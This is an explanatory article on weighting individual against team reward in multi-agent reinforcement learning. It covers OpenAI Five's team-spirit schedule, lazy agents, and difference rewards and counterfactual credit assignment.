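# Blending individual and team reward in multi-agent training, and the behavior it selects

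## Individual reward, team reward and the weight between them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. It observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

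Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions change what the others see and earn. The designer must decide how much one agent's reward should depend on another agent's results. An individual reward includes only what an agent earns through its own actions, while a team reward gives every member of a group the same number. Many designs mix the two. The proportions affect whether game-playing agents fight over kills, whether some sit idle while others work, whether a team divides its labor, and whether agents that ought to compete start to cooperate in ways that harm others.

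### Shared and conflicting interests

Agents' interests can coincide entirely, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi, or clash entirely, as in Go. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) studies the mixed-motive games in between, where incentives sometimes agree and sometimes conflict.

The best-known mixed-motive games are social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, the group's total rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation, but the agent can still do better by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives its partner 3 and an agent that defects takes 1 for itself. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a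 lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever its partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium (a set of behaviors from which no agent gains by changing its own alone), although both agents would do better if they both cooperated.

In self-play, an agent trains by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. The newest policy played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Copies of one neural network controlled all five heroes on a team, but each hero had its own reward, so individual and team reward could still differ. Other experimenters give each agent a separate network, as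 Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* to let agents settle into different behavior.

Agents that learn separately usually treat one another as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. When all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, whatever the reward.

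### The mixing formula

In OpenAI Five a single number, which its developers called "team spirit", set the mixture. Write ρ_i for the individual reward of agent i, mean(ρ) for the average over the n members of the team, and τ for the team weight, a number from 0 to 1. The reward on which agent i trains is

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ)

Suppose one of five teammates earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. At τ = 0 the earner receives 10 and its teammates receive nothing. At τ = 0.5 the earner receives 5 + 1 = 6 and each teammate receives 1. At τ = 1 all five receive 2. The total is 10 in each case because the reward taken from individuals is returned through the team average.

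At τ = 0.5 the earner puts in half of its 10 but keeps more than half. It belongs to the team over which the average runs, so a fifth of its contribution returns to it. The fraction of its own reward that an agent ends up with is the retained share:

s = (1 − τ) + τ/n = 1 − τ(n − 1)/n

In the 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues, an agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and the other n − 1 members split the rest equally. In the team of five, τ = 0.5 corresponds to s = 0.6, and each teammate receives a tenth of the earner's reward. Full sharing corresponds to s = 1/n and gives every agent the group's total reward divided by n.

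The effect of a given τ depends on team size. Under full sharing (τ = 1), an agent keeps half of its own earnings in a pair, a fifth in a team of five and a hundredth in a group of 100. The retained share s gives this fraction directly, while τ does not. It can also fall below 1/n, which no τ between 0 and 1 allows. At s = 0, an agent's reward comes entirely from what others earn.

### Other ways to set the same dial

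Game theorists had proposed several versions of this mixture before OpenAI Five. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, compare four of them and prove that simple formulas convert one into another. One of the four, which Chen and Kempe proposed in 2008, is the team-spirit formula with a different letter in place of τ. The other three multiply the group's total, or the total of everyone else, by a coefficient. The table below applies each rule to the same five teammates. W is the sum of all individual rewards, and every coefficient is set to match τ = 0.5.

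| Rule | Reward of agent i | Setting | Earner | Each teammate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team weight | (1 − τ)ρ_i + τW/n | τ = 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Retained share | sρ_i + (1 − s)(W − ρ_i)/(n − 1) | s = 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Bonus on the group total | ρ_i + αW | α = 0.2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Own reward mixed with the group total | (1 − γ)ρ_i + γW | γ = 1/6 | 10 | 1.67 | 16.67 |
| Own reward mixed with the others' total | (1 − δ)ρ_i + δ(W − ρ_i) | δ = 1/7 | 8.57 | 1.43 | 14.29 |

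In every row the earner receives six times as much as a teammate. That ratio determines the incentives, so the rows differ only in overall scale. A team bonus of α multiplies the total by 1 + αn, which doubles it here. Dividing all rewards by the same factor restores the original total, and Apt and Schäfer show that this does not change the equilibria. The total stays fixed only if the shares of each agent's earnings, summed over everyone who receives them, equal 1. Adding a bonus to an intact individual reward raises that sum above 1.

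Whether the inflated total matters depends on who supplies the extra reward. Willis and colleagues object that added prosocial rewards often have no source, which makes them a poor basis for a contract between independent parties. A designer who trains all the agents can simply create the reward. Even then, its scale can matter relative to terms that do not grow with it. If a bonus doubles the reward for the task, a fixed penalty for malformed commands has half as much relative weight as before.

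McKee and colleagues use an angle that works differently from the dial. They plot an agent's own reward on one axis and the other agents' average reward on the second, then take the angle of the resulting point. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with 45° is prosocial and one with 90° is altruistic. The agent keeps its own reward in full and receives a penalty proportional to the gap between its target and the actual angle. In the example of the five teammates, the earner's actual angle is 0°, so if its target is 45°, the gap is 45°.

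A target angle has no general conversion to τ, because the penalty depends on how reward is divided rather than on how much there is. An agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100. At τ = 1, an agent's reward depends only on the average, regardless of who earned it.

### Averaging individual rewards and scoring a joint result

The mixing formula starts from individual rewards, but some results are shared by the whole team. In OpenAI Five, each hero received a reward for the gold it gained, and all five heroes received 5 each for a win. The reward for gold is an example of shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate results that speeds up learning. The team weight τ changes how the reward for gold is divided among the heroes, but it doesn't change the reward for winning. If every hero gets 5, the average is also 5, so the formula returns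 5 at any τ. A shared result also adds more to the team's total reward than its nominal size suggests. A win adds 25 in total, while a reward of 5 for one hero's gold adds only 5.

When a team of four language models works on one problem, its joint score can be the sum, the average or the best of the agents' individual scores. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. If one agent succeeds, the sum is 1, the average is 0.25 and the best score is 1. If all four succeed, the sum is 4 and the average is 1, but the best score is still 1. For a team of fixed size, the sum and the average favor the same behavior because one is a multiple of the other. The best score favors different behavior because a second correct answer doesn't increase it.

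Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, reward teams of small language models according to the best score among their members. Every agent receives the full reward if at least one member finds the answer, minus a penalty of up to a quarter for the text the team generated. They argue that summing the scores would give a larger team more reward merely for its size. Averaging them would reward each member for getting its own answer right, so the agents would probably work separately and then debate whose answer to adopt. Using the best score frees three of the four agents to search elsewhere or pass on information. But it also rewards them if they do nothing, and the text penalty slightly favors doing nothing whenever the team would have found the answer anyway.

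*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead sums the rewards of all agents in an organization of up to nine, in which a lead agent hires specialists. Both designs are team rewards in that every member trains on the same number, but they can favor different behavior.

### What training selects

A reward scheme "selects" a behavior when training with it reinforces that behavior, whether or not the designer intended it. Jha and colleagues, for example, run eight independent team attempts at each problem. They compute each team's advantage, which measures how much better its outcome was than expected, by subtracting the average reward of the eight teams from the team's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two teams succeed with a reward near 1 and six get 0, the successful teams have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failed ones about −0.6. Training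 then makes every piece of text from a successful team more likely and every piece from a failed team less likely, so the effects on behavior common to both kinds of team cancel out.

That calculation doesn't account for who did the work, so a member that contributed nothing to a success gets the same advantage as the member that solved the problem. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights that all their agents share to a gene pool, in which successful roles spread together with the actions that went with them. The comparison is apt within limits, since this kind of selection also carries along whatever happened to accompany success.

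The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a trained system will tend to have whatever internal patterns lead to behavior that gets those patterns reinforced. Several different motives can meet this condition, because they all produce well-rewarded behavior. An agent that helps its teammates after training with a shared reward may have acquired a concern for the team's score, or just a habit of helping in situations like those it trained on. Reward figures alone do not distinguish the two.

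### Two effects of sharing

Sharing reward changes which behavior is best for an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a selfish agent gains 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. With full sharing, it gets half of 1 by defecting and half of 3 by cooperating, so cooperating is better. The amount of sharing needed to make cooperation the better choice varies from game to game. Garrido-Merchán stresses that even with full sharing, agents that choose separately may pick different joint plans when several are equally good. For example, two agents that must meet at either of two doors have identical interests but may go to different doors.

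Sharing also changes how clearly an agent can see the result of its own action. Suppose that the individual rewards of five teammates fluctuate independently and by equal amounts, and that one agent finds an action that raises only its own reward. The ratio of that improvement to the fluctuations in the reward the agent receives is 95% as large at τ = 0.5 as at τ = 0, but only 45% as large at τ = 1, so most of the loss comes above τ = 0.5. For a team of n, full sharing divides the ratio by the square root of n, which leaves an agent in a team of 100 with a tenth of the original. The loss is greater still if teammates' rewards rise and fall together, as they would in a battle.

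The opposite holds for actions that benefit another agent. If an agent's action earns its partner a reward of 3, the agent's own reward doesn't reflect that benefit at τ = 0, and does so only when rewards are shared.

Researchers knew by the late 1990s that the two effects can be separated. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes how an agent in a large system struggles to discern its own influence on a team reward, and proposes subtracting a term from that reward to remove much of the noise from other agents' activity. The result, called a difference reward, keeps the agent's interests in line with the group's. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that it usually has a far better signal-to-noise ratio than a plain team reward.

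A reward generally cannot be both perfectly aligned with the group and a perfectly clear signal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore recommends emphasizing alignment increasingly as the agents approach an equilibrium. Berner and colleagues took a similar approach with OpenAI Five. They used a lower team weight early in training, when heroes were still learning to fight and needed a clear signal, with full sharing as the eventual goal.

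## Raising the team share during training: OpenAI Five

OpenAI raised the team weight τ from 0.3 to 1 during the training run that produced OpenAI Five, which lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. By the time the system beat the world champions, OG, on April 13, 2019, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, according to OpenAI.

The two teams in Dota 2 defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes grow stronger with the gold and experience they gain by killing creeps and enemy heroes. The gold for a creep goes to the hero that lands the final blow, known as a last hit. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions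 in that time.

The five copies of the network receive nearly identical information about the game, plus an input that identifies the hero each copy controls. Hand-written rules handle a few tasks, such as buying items.

### Rewards for one hero and rewards for all five

Berner and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to write the list of rewards at the start of the project, and they changed it little afterward. The table below shows some of these rewards. The last column gives the result of the mixing formula at τ = 1.

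| Event | Recipients before sharing | Listed reward | Reward to the hero responsible at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | All five | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | All five | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Destroying a barracks | All five | 6 | 6 |
| Losing the courier, a unit that carries items | All five | −2 | −2 |
| Gaining 100 gold | One hero | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Dying | One hero | −1 | −0.2 |
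| Killing an enemy hero (correction) | One hero | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Last hit on a creep (correction) | One hero | −0.16 | −0.03 |

At τ = 0, a listed reward of 1 is worth the same to a hero whether it goes to that hero alone or to the whole team. At τ = 1, an individual reward of 1 is split into 0.2 for each of the five heroes, while a team reward of 1 still gives each hero 1. Team events therefore count five times more relative to individual ones than at τ = 0. An outermost tower is worth as much to a hero as 375 gold of its own at τ = 0 and 1,875 gold at τ = 1.

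The heroes therefore had a common interest even at τ = 0, the setting Berner and colleagues describe as "every hero for themselves." All five still received the full reward for a win or a destroyed tower, wherever they were on the map.

Two events in the table have negative rewards although they help the team. Killing an enemy hero brings so much gold and experience that Berner and colleagues deducted 0.6 to keep the total reward in proportion. For the same reason, they deducted 0.16 from each last hit, which leaves it worth about 0.4. The deductions apply to the hero that lands the final blow, so they also narrow the reward gap between that hero and a teammate that did most of the damage, although this gap disappears anyway at τ = 1.

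The values in the table apply at the start of a game. Heroes become so much stronger over time that rewards from the last minutes would otherwise dominate training. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour 100 gold is worth 0.13 rather than 0.6. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's.

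### The case for starting low

Berner and colleagues always intended to finish at τ = 1, because they wanted each hero to act for the success of the whole team. They started lower to reduce the variance of the gradient, which is an estimate of how to adjust the network, computed from a batch of games. When a hero with τ = 0 first kills an enemy, it receives the whole reward, and training reinforces what it just did. At τ = 1 it receives only a fifth of that reward, mixed with rewards from whatever its four teammates were doing. In the first training games the heroes wander aimlessly, so much of what the teammates add is due to chance.

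The individual rewards exist largely to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a result. A reward for gold comes seconds after the blow that earned it, while the reward for winning may come half an hour later. Sharing the reward for gold among five heroes loses part of that advantage.

A low τ also does little harm early in training. An agent must first learn to move, aim and retreat, and those skills are useful whether a hero plays for itself or for its team. Individual and team reward conflict more once several heroes are good enough to compete for the same kill.

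Sharing rewards adds little noise at the starting value of τ = 0.3. A hero keeps 76% of its own reward, and if its teammates' rewards fluctuate independently, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 99% of what it would be with purely selfish reward. At τ = 0.8, these figures fall to 36% and 75%.

The published schedules differ because they come from different runs. OpenAI (2018) described a system from early June 2018, before the main run began, in which τ rose from 0 to 1. In the main run, τ started at 0.3 and had reached 1 by November 28, 2018. The agent that beat OG had therefore trained under full sharing for at least four and a half months.

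In mid-2019 Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. They kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it further to 1 but stopped because Rerun was already winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Full sharing was evidently not necessary for play at that level. The result does not establish that 0.8 is better than 1, since Rerun also had the advantage of learning one fixed version of the game, whereas the original agent had to adapt to more than twenty changes to the game, its inputs or its network over ten months.

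Some later designers did not start with a low team share. Zarov and colleagues train every agent only on the collective result throughout, and Jha and colleagues rely on comparisons between whole teams. Their agents begin as language models that already have many of the basic skills, so there is less reason to start with a phase of individual reward.

### What the test of different team weights covered

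Berner and colleagues compared team weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in separate runs of about a week, with batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. They measured strength with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. On their scale, random play rates 0, and a simple scripted bot that can beat beginners rates about 105. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

The run with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. The runs at 0.3 (the default) and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 needed the fewest updates to reach ratings of 150 and 175.

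The best team weight thus rose as the agents improved, as expected from the argument for a schedule. But the evidence is weak, because Berner and colleagues could not repeat every setting, and four runs with identical default settings differed by about 2 points. Each run also kept its team weight constant, so the results don't show whether raising it gradually works better.

The larger gap is at the top of the scale, where the version that beat OG rated 254, 79 points above the highest threshold in the comparison. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 is best later in training, since it matches the reward they ultimately care about, but the runs stopped long before they could show this. They also did not derive Rerun's schedule from the comparison. Rerun kept τ at 0.3 until it rated about 210, although 0.5 had been faster by a rating of 150, and they call the schedule far from optimized.

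TrueSkill also combines the two effects of sharing, on gradient noise and on incentives. The early lead of τ = 0 is consistent with a clearer signal speeding up learning, but we can't tell from a rating based on wins whether that lead, or the later lead of τ = 0.5, came from a less noisy gradient or a better incentive.

Berner and colleagues also trained a version that received reward only for winning or losing. Every hero on a team then gets the same reward at any τ, so this amounts to full sharing from the first game, with no individual phase. The agent learned far more slowly than one with the usual rewards, but it reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the scripted bot. It played the opening less effectively and appeared to coordinate its fights later in the game. Individual reward sped up learning, but the agents could learn some coordination without it.

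*Megaverse* (2021), which introduces a fast simulator for 3D tasks, independently tested the same formula with teams of two and four agents, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. In seven of the eight tasks, sharing rewards either made no difference or lowered performance. The tasks where performance fell included some in which agents could score well while ignoring one another.

The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower and earn more for each box the higher they place it. Without sharing, two agents did about as well as one, and four did consistently worse, because they competed for the reward. Sharing improved results for both team sizes. This fits the trade-off behind the schedule, in which sharing always adds noise but corrects incentives only where selfish agents get in one another's way. The experiment compared a rising τ with no sharing, so it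 doesn't show whether the gradual rise mattered.

### Kill-stealing, rescue and sacrifice

Under this formula, a hero gains less from stealing a teammate's kill as τ rises. Suppose a kill is worth K to the hero that lands the final blow, and one hero takes a kill its teammate was about to finish. K moves from the teammate to the thief and the team average stays the same, so the thief gains (1 − τ)K, which is K at τ = 0, 0.7K at τ = 0.3, 0.2K at τ = 0.8 and nothing at τ = 1. A hero then has a reason to take the kill only if the team benefits, for instance because the enemy might otherwise escape.

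The reported behavior matches this. *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018) reports that the bots at first acted selfishly and stole kills from each other, then began to work together as the developers turned up team spirit. τ changed over the course of training, though the article's wording suggests that it changed within a match. Brooke Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, told Gershgorn that the bots started "caring more about team fighting, and saving one another."

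The same reasoning applies to rescues. A teammate's death lowers the team average by 0.2, so preventing it is worth 0.2τ to the rescuer, which is nothing at τ = 0, 0.06 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1. If the rescuer dies in the teammate's place, its own death lowers its reward by 1 at τ = 0, 0.36 at τ = 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 1. Considering deaths alone, a hero loses by this trade at any τ below 1 and breaks even at τ = 1, where other consequences decide whether the trade is worthwhile, such as which of the two heroes is more useful alive.

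At the 2019 match against OG, OpenAI let people play alongside the bots. Dota 2 commentator Sheever, who was one of them, said afterward that her bot teammate "gave his life for me at some point." The agent had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, so the behavior may have carried over from games in which sacrifice was rewarded. But a single death is weak evidence of sacrifice. Berner and colleagues note that the final agent often attacked with low-health heroes when it estimated that the risk was worthwhile, and some of those attacks would have ended in deaths that looked like sacrifices.

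Of all the observed behavior, the decline in kill-stealing is the most likely to be an effect of τ. The formula predicts both the stealing and its disappearance, and the changes came in the predicted order. But the evidence is a journalist's account that gives no counts of stolen kills. The bots were also becoming more skilled in the same weeks, and no published run held τ at 0 long enough to show whether skilled, selfish bots would have kept stealing.

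### Grouping, abandoned lanes and gold for supports

OpenAI's 2018 post lists other habits that observers read as teamwork; the commentator Blitz said the team felt like "five selfless players." The bots grouped up to destroy towers before their opponents could organize a defense. They repeatedly gave up their own safe lane, one of the two outer lanes, to control the enemy's. They also let support heroes, which human teams usually put last in line for resources, collect a lot of gold and experience early.

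Heroes can learn to group together without a high team weight, because all five receive the full reward for a destroyed tower at any τ, and several heroes destroy it faster than one. Berner and colleagues also report that the main run's agent favored large group fights early in training, probably while τ was still low, and later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind.

At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whatever came toward them. This brought more reward in the short term but left the resources in the other lanes uncollected. Berner and colleagues responded by assigning heroes to random lanes in training and deducting 0.15 from their reward for each second spent in the wrong one. A later comparison of training with and without the assignments found little benefit from them.

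The abandoned lane has another possible cause. During the 2018 run, OpenAI also made the agents give more weight to later rewards, raising the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. With this longer horizon, even a selfish hero might give up gold now for a stronger position later. OpenAI cited the bots' willingness to trade short-term gold for map control as a sign of long-term planning. Attributing the tactic to τ would require a run in which the horizon stayed fixed.

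Full reward sharing is compatible with giving gold to support heroes but doesn't guarantee it. At τ = 1, collecting 100 gold adds 0.12 to every hero's reward regardless of who collects it, so no hero has a private reason to hoard gold, and the agents learn whichever distribution leads to more reward later on. In 2018 that meant giving supports gold early. Berner and colleagues report that as the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do.

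The rules also shaped the style of play. In the matches before late August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas the normal game gives each team one courier that can die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the bots' "signature high-pressure playstyle" to these couriers, which kept bringing healing items so the heroes could continue attacking.

A high τ can make coordination worthwhile, but agents also need a way to coordinate. Irpan, a reinforcement-learning researcher, was at first struck that a single number could be the only direct encouragement for teamwork. On reflection he found the coordination less surprising, because each agent could see its teammates' positions, health and spells and so work out what they had just done. It probably also helped that every hero ran a copy of the same network, since each agent had trained with teammates that reacted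 as it would.

The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that lost to professionals in August 2018. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training, so it isn't evidence that τ helped either.

### Random team weights and the Divine Rapier

When Berner and colleagues first introduced team spirit, they tried drawing τ at random from four values for each game and letting the agent observe the value. They hoped that a mixture of very selfish and very selfless games would lead the agent to explore different styles of play. After a short time they decided it wasn't helping and dropped it. With more training, the experiment could have compared how one network plays the same game under different team weights, a comparison that is missing from the record.

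After the experiment, the 128 learned numbers that had represented τ stayed in the network with no further purpose, because OpenAI's tools for modifying a partly trained network could not easily remove an input. A team member later discovered that replacing these numbers with zeros raised the agent's win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues don't know why zeros worked, but they believe training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often. Even with full sharing, each hero received a team reward that only approximated winning.

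The other episode involved the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its holder dies and can then be picked up by either side. OpenAI added it to the main run on November 28, 2018 and noticed no harm. When Berner and colleagues included it in Rerun, both reward and TrueSkill fell as the agents began to use it. They repeated the experiment without the item, and TrueSkill kept rising.

They hypothesize that the main run avoided the problem because τ had already reached 1 when the item was added. An item that changes hands can make rewards more variable, so the network has more trouble learning to predict them, and training uses those predictions to evaluate each action. Sharing rewards could reduce some of this variation. If one hero drops the Rapier and a teammate picks it up, the first can expect to earn less and the second more, while the team average may barely change. In that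 case averaging removes noise, whereas early in training it mostly adds noise from teammates. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation in this way when an enemy takes the item.

Experience could explain the difference as well as τ does, because the main run had trained for about 186,000 iterations before its agents first encountered the Rapier, more than three times as many as Rerun's total. Berner and colleagues did not report runs that introduced the item at the same skill level but with different team weights.

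## Learning from a shared reward: noise, idle agents and credit assignment

An agent trained on the average reward of a team of n needs about n times as much experience to learn the value of its own actions as one trained on its individual reward. Researchers have long tried to reduce the experience needed by estimating each agent's contribution to the shared result. These estimates help in some settings, but a simpler method that doesn't use them later did as well on the best-known test tasks.

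### The cost in samples

Agents need the extra experience because sharing reward lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, as described in the first section. Suppose again that individual rewards fluctuate independently, each with standard deviation σ, and that an action raises only one agent's reward, by d. Under full sharing, the average reward rises by d/n, while its standard deviation falls only to σ/√n.

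Averaging over m games divides the noise by √m. With individual reward, the agent needs σ²/d² games to bring the noise down to the size of the improvement. Under full sharing, it needs (σ/√n)² / (d/n)² = nσ²/d² games, n times as many.

At intermediate team weights, the agent receives the retained share s of its own reward and τ/n of each teammate's. The same calculation multiplies the number of games by

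1 + (n − 1)(τ/n)² / s²

| Team weight τ | 2 agents | 5 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 2.65 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 4.62 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

In a large team, almost all of the extra experience that sharing reward requires comes as τ approaches 1. A hundred agents need less than twice as much experience as selfish agents at τ = 0.9, but a hundred times as much at τ = 1. If noise were the only problem, keeping a small individual share of the reward would remove most of it. OpenAI Five's comparison of team weights cannot confirm this, because it measured the combined effect of noise and incentives.

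If the rewards of every pair of teammates have correlation c, full sharing multiplies the number of games needed by n(1 + (n − 1)c), which is 15 for five agents with c = 0.5. However, training usually subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one before evaluating an action. When a battle is visibly going badly, the prediction falls along with the reward, so only the variation that the prediction misses counts as noise.

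### How lazy agents arise

Besides slowing learning through noise, a shared reward can teach an agent to stop trying. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They illustrate it with two soccer players trained on the number of goals their team scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other leads to a worse result on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

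Suppose the stronger player scores with 40% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to its teammate, the team loses 0.3 expected goals, so training under a shared reward makes the weaker player less likely to shoot again. It stops shooting, even though it might have reached 40% with practice. With individual reward, it would have kept shooting, because a 10% chance of scoring is better than none.

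A lazy agent of this kind is not shirking, because shooting carries no penalty for the weaker player and the team does score less while that player learns. An agent has a reason to shirk only if acting itself carries a penalty, as generating text does in Jha and colleagues' language-model teams.

Sunehag and colleagues found lazy agents when a single learner chose the actions of both players. Agents that learn separately from a team reward have a related problem because they cannot see everything their teammates do. If an agent is wandering in an empty corner when a teammate delivers an item on the far side of the map, training reinforces the wandering, because the agent observed nothing that explains the reward.

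Sunehag and colleagues tested several designs on pairs of agents in small mazes, with ten runs per design on each of seven tasks. In one task, the agents fetched items from the far side of the map, earning the team 3 points for picking one up and 5 for bringing it back. In the hardest version, which had a single narrow corridor, one agent remained lazy even under the method they proposed when each agent had its own network. The problem disappeared when the agents shared a network and each received a label identifying it.

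Sharing a network helps because the idle agent can use what the active agent learns. But it caused problems in another task, where one agent received ten times as much reward as its partner for the same item, and a single network had to predict rewards on both scales.

### Three robots and two sites

Both problems would be easier if each agent's reward reflected what it added to the team's score. For example, suppose there are three robots, A, B and C, and two sites, and the team scores 1 for each site with at least one robot on it. A and B are on site 1 and C is on site 2, so the team's score is 2.

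| Reward scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward: 1 for standing on a site | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Team reward: the team's score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference reward: the score minus the score without the robot | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A disappeared, B would still cover site 1, so A adds nothing, and the same is true of B. If C disappeared, the score would fall to 1. Only the difference reward gives C a different value from A and B.

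Changing the team weight τ does not help here, because all three robots earn the same. The individual rewards count site 1 twice, so they add up to 3 while the team scores 2. If all three robots crowded onto site 1, each would still earn 1, even with individual rewards fully shared, and none would have a reason to move. The difference reward gives a robot 0 for staying and 1 for moving to the empty site.

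A and B each receive a difference reward of zero because either could leave site 1 without lowering the score. But if both leave at once, the site will be empty. A difference reward measures what an agent adds given what its teammates are doing now, and it does not coordinate their moves.

### Why difference rewards keep the team's ranking

Write G for the team reward, a_i for agent i's action, a_−i for everyone else's actions and c_i for the default action. The difference reward is

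D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the subtracted term as the reward the team would have received without the agent, a definition it traces to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. Other versions replace the agent's action with a default. In both cases, the subtracted term does not depend on the action the agent took. If the agent switches actions while its teammates' actions stay fixed, and the team reward rises by 3, the difference reward also rises by 3. The agent's best action is therefore the same under both rewards.

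The subtraction still removes noise. If the team reward is a sum of independent contributions, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, leaving only the agent's own. The n-fold penalty then disappears. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* argues more generally that the reward after subtraction responds to the agent's own choices as strongly as before and usually responds much less to everyone else's.

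Changing τ comes with no such guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting is better at τ = 0 and cooperating is better at τ = 1. A designer who lowers τ to get a clearer signal may therefore also change which action is better for the agent.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, argue that maximizing a weighted mixture of the two rewards is not the same as maximizing the actual objective, and that training on a mixture tends to swing between the two goals. In their simulation, four bodyguards share a reward for shielding a person from ten bystanders, and each is penalized for standing too close to that person or too far away. Their alternative trains one network to predict the team reward and another to predict the individual reward, then updates the agent's policy with the sum of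 the two resulting adjustments. Learning was more stable with this method, but summing the adjustments amounts to weighting the two rewards equally. The method therefore mainly improves how the agent learns each reward and leaves a fixed trade-off between them.

The guarantee for difference rewards is also limited in tasks with many steps, because it applies to one decision at a time. An agent's earlier actions can change how much reward the team would lose if the agent later took the default action. Suppose a robot jams a door and then has to hold it open. The team earns no more than before, but the door would close without the robot, so the robot earns a positive difference reward at every step. Comparing whole episodes with and without the robot would avoid this, but would require a separate simulation for each agent.

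### Choosing what to subtract

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer asked which reward each member of a group should receive so that the group does well. One of the two answers they studied, the "wonderful life utility", is a difference reward with a fixed default. It ranks an agent's actions as the team reward does, whichever default the designer picks, but the default affects how much noise remains.

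The second answer subtracts the average over what the agent might have done instead:

AU_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − Σ π_i(a′)·G(a′, a_−i)

Here π_i(a′) is the probability that the agent chooses action a′, and the sum runs over all its actions. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that the name "aristocrat utility" loosely refers to comparing an agent's actual action with its average one. Aristocrat utility gives the clearest signal, in Wolpert and Tumer's sense, among rewards that subtract a term the agent's own action doesn't affect.

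For the three robots, suppose that C picks either site with equal probability. With A and B on site 1, the team scores 2 if C picks site 2 and 1 if it picks site 1, for an average of 1.5. C's aristocrat utility for picking site 2 is therefore 0.5. Once C picks site 2 90% of the time, the average is 1.9 and the utility falls to 0.1. The utility measures how much is left to learn from the choice, so it would be a poor reward for C's continuing contribution.

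Both utilities depend on what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently, which ordinary experience does not reveal. In a simulator, the designer can run each alternative separately. Elsewhere, someone has to estimate the score.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimate it with a neural network. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's total future reward Q(s, u) from the full state s and the joint action u of all the agents. The advantage of agent i's action is then

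A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′)·Q(s, (u_−i, u′))

This is the aristocrat utility with the immediate team reward replaced by Q, which predicts reward over the rest of the game and so includes the later consequences of each action. It needs no default action or extra simulations. The subtracted term does not depend on the action chosen, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. After training, the agents no longer need the critic, and each can act on its own observations.

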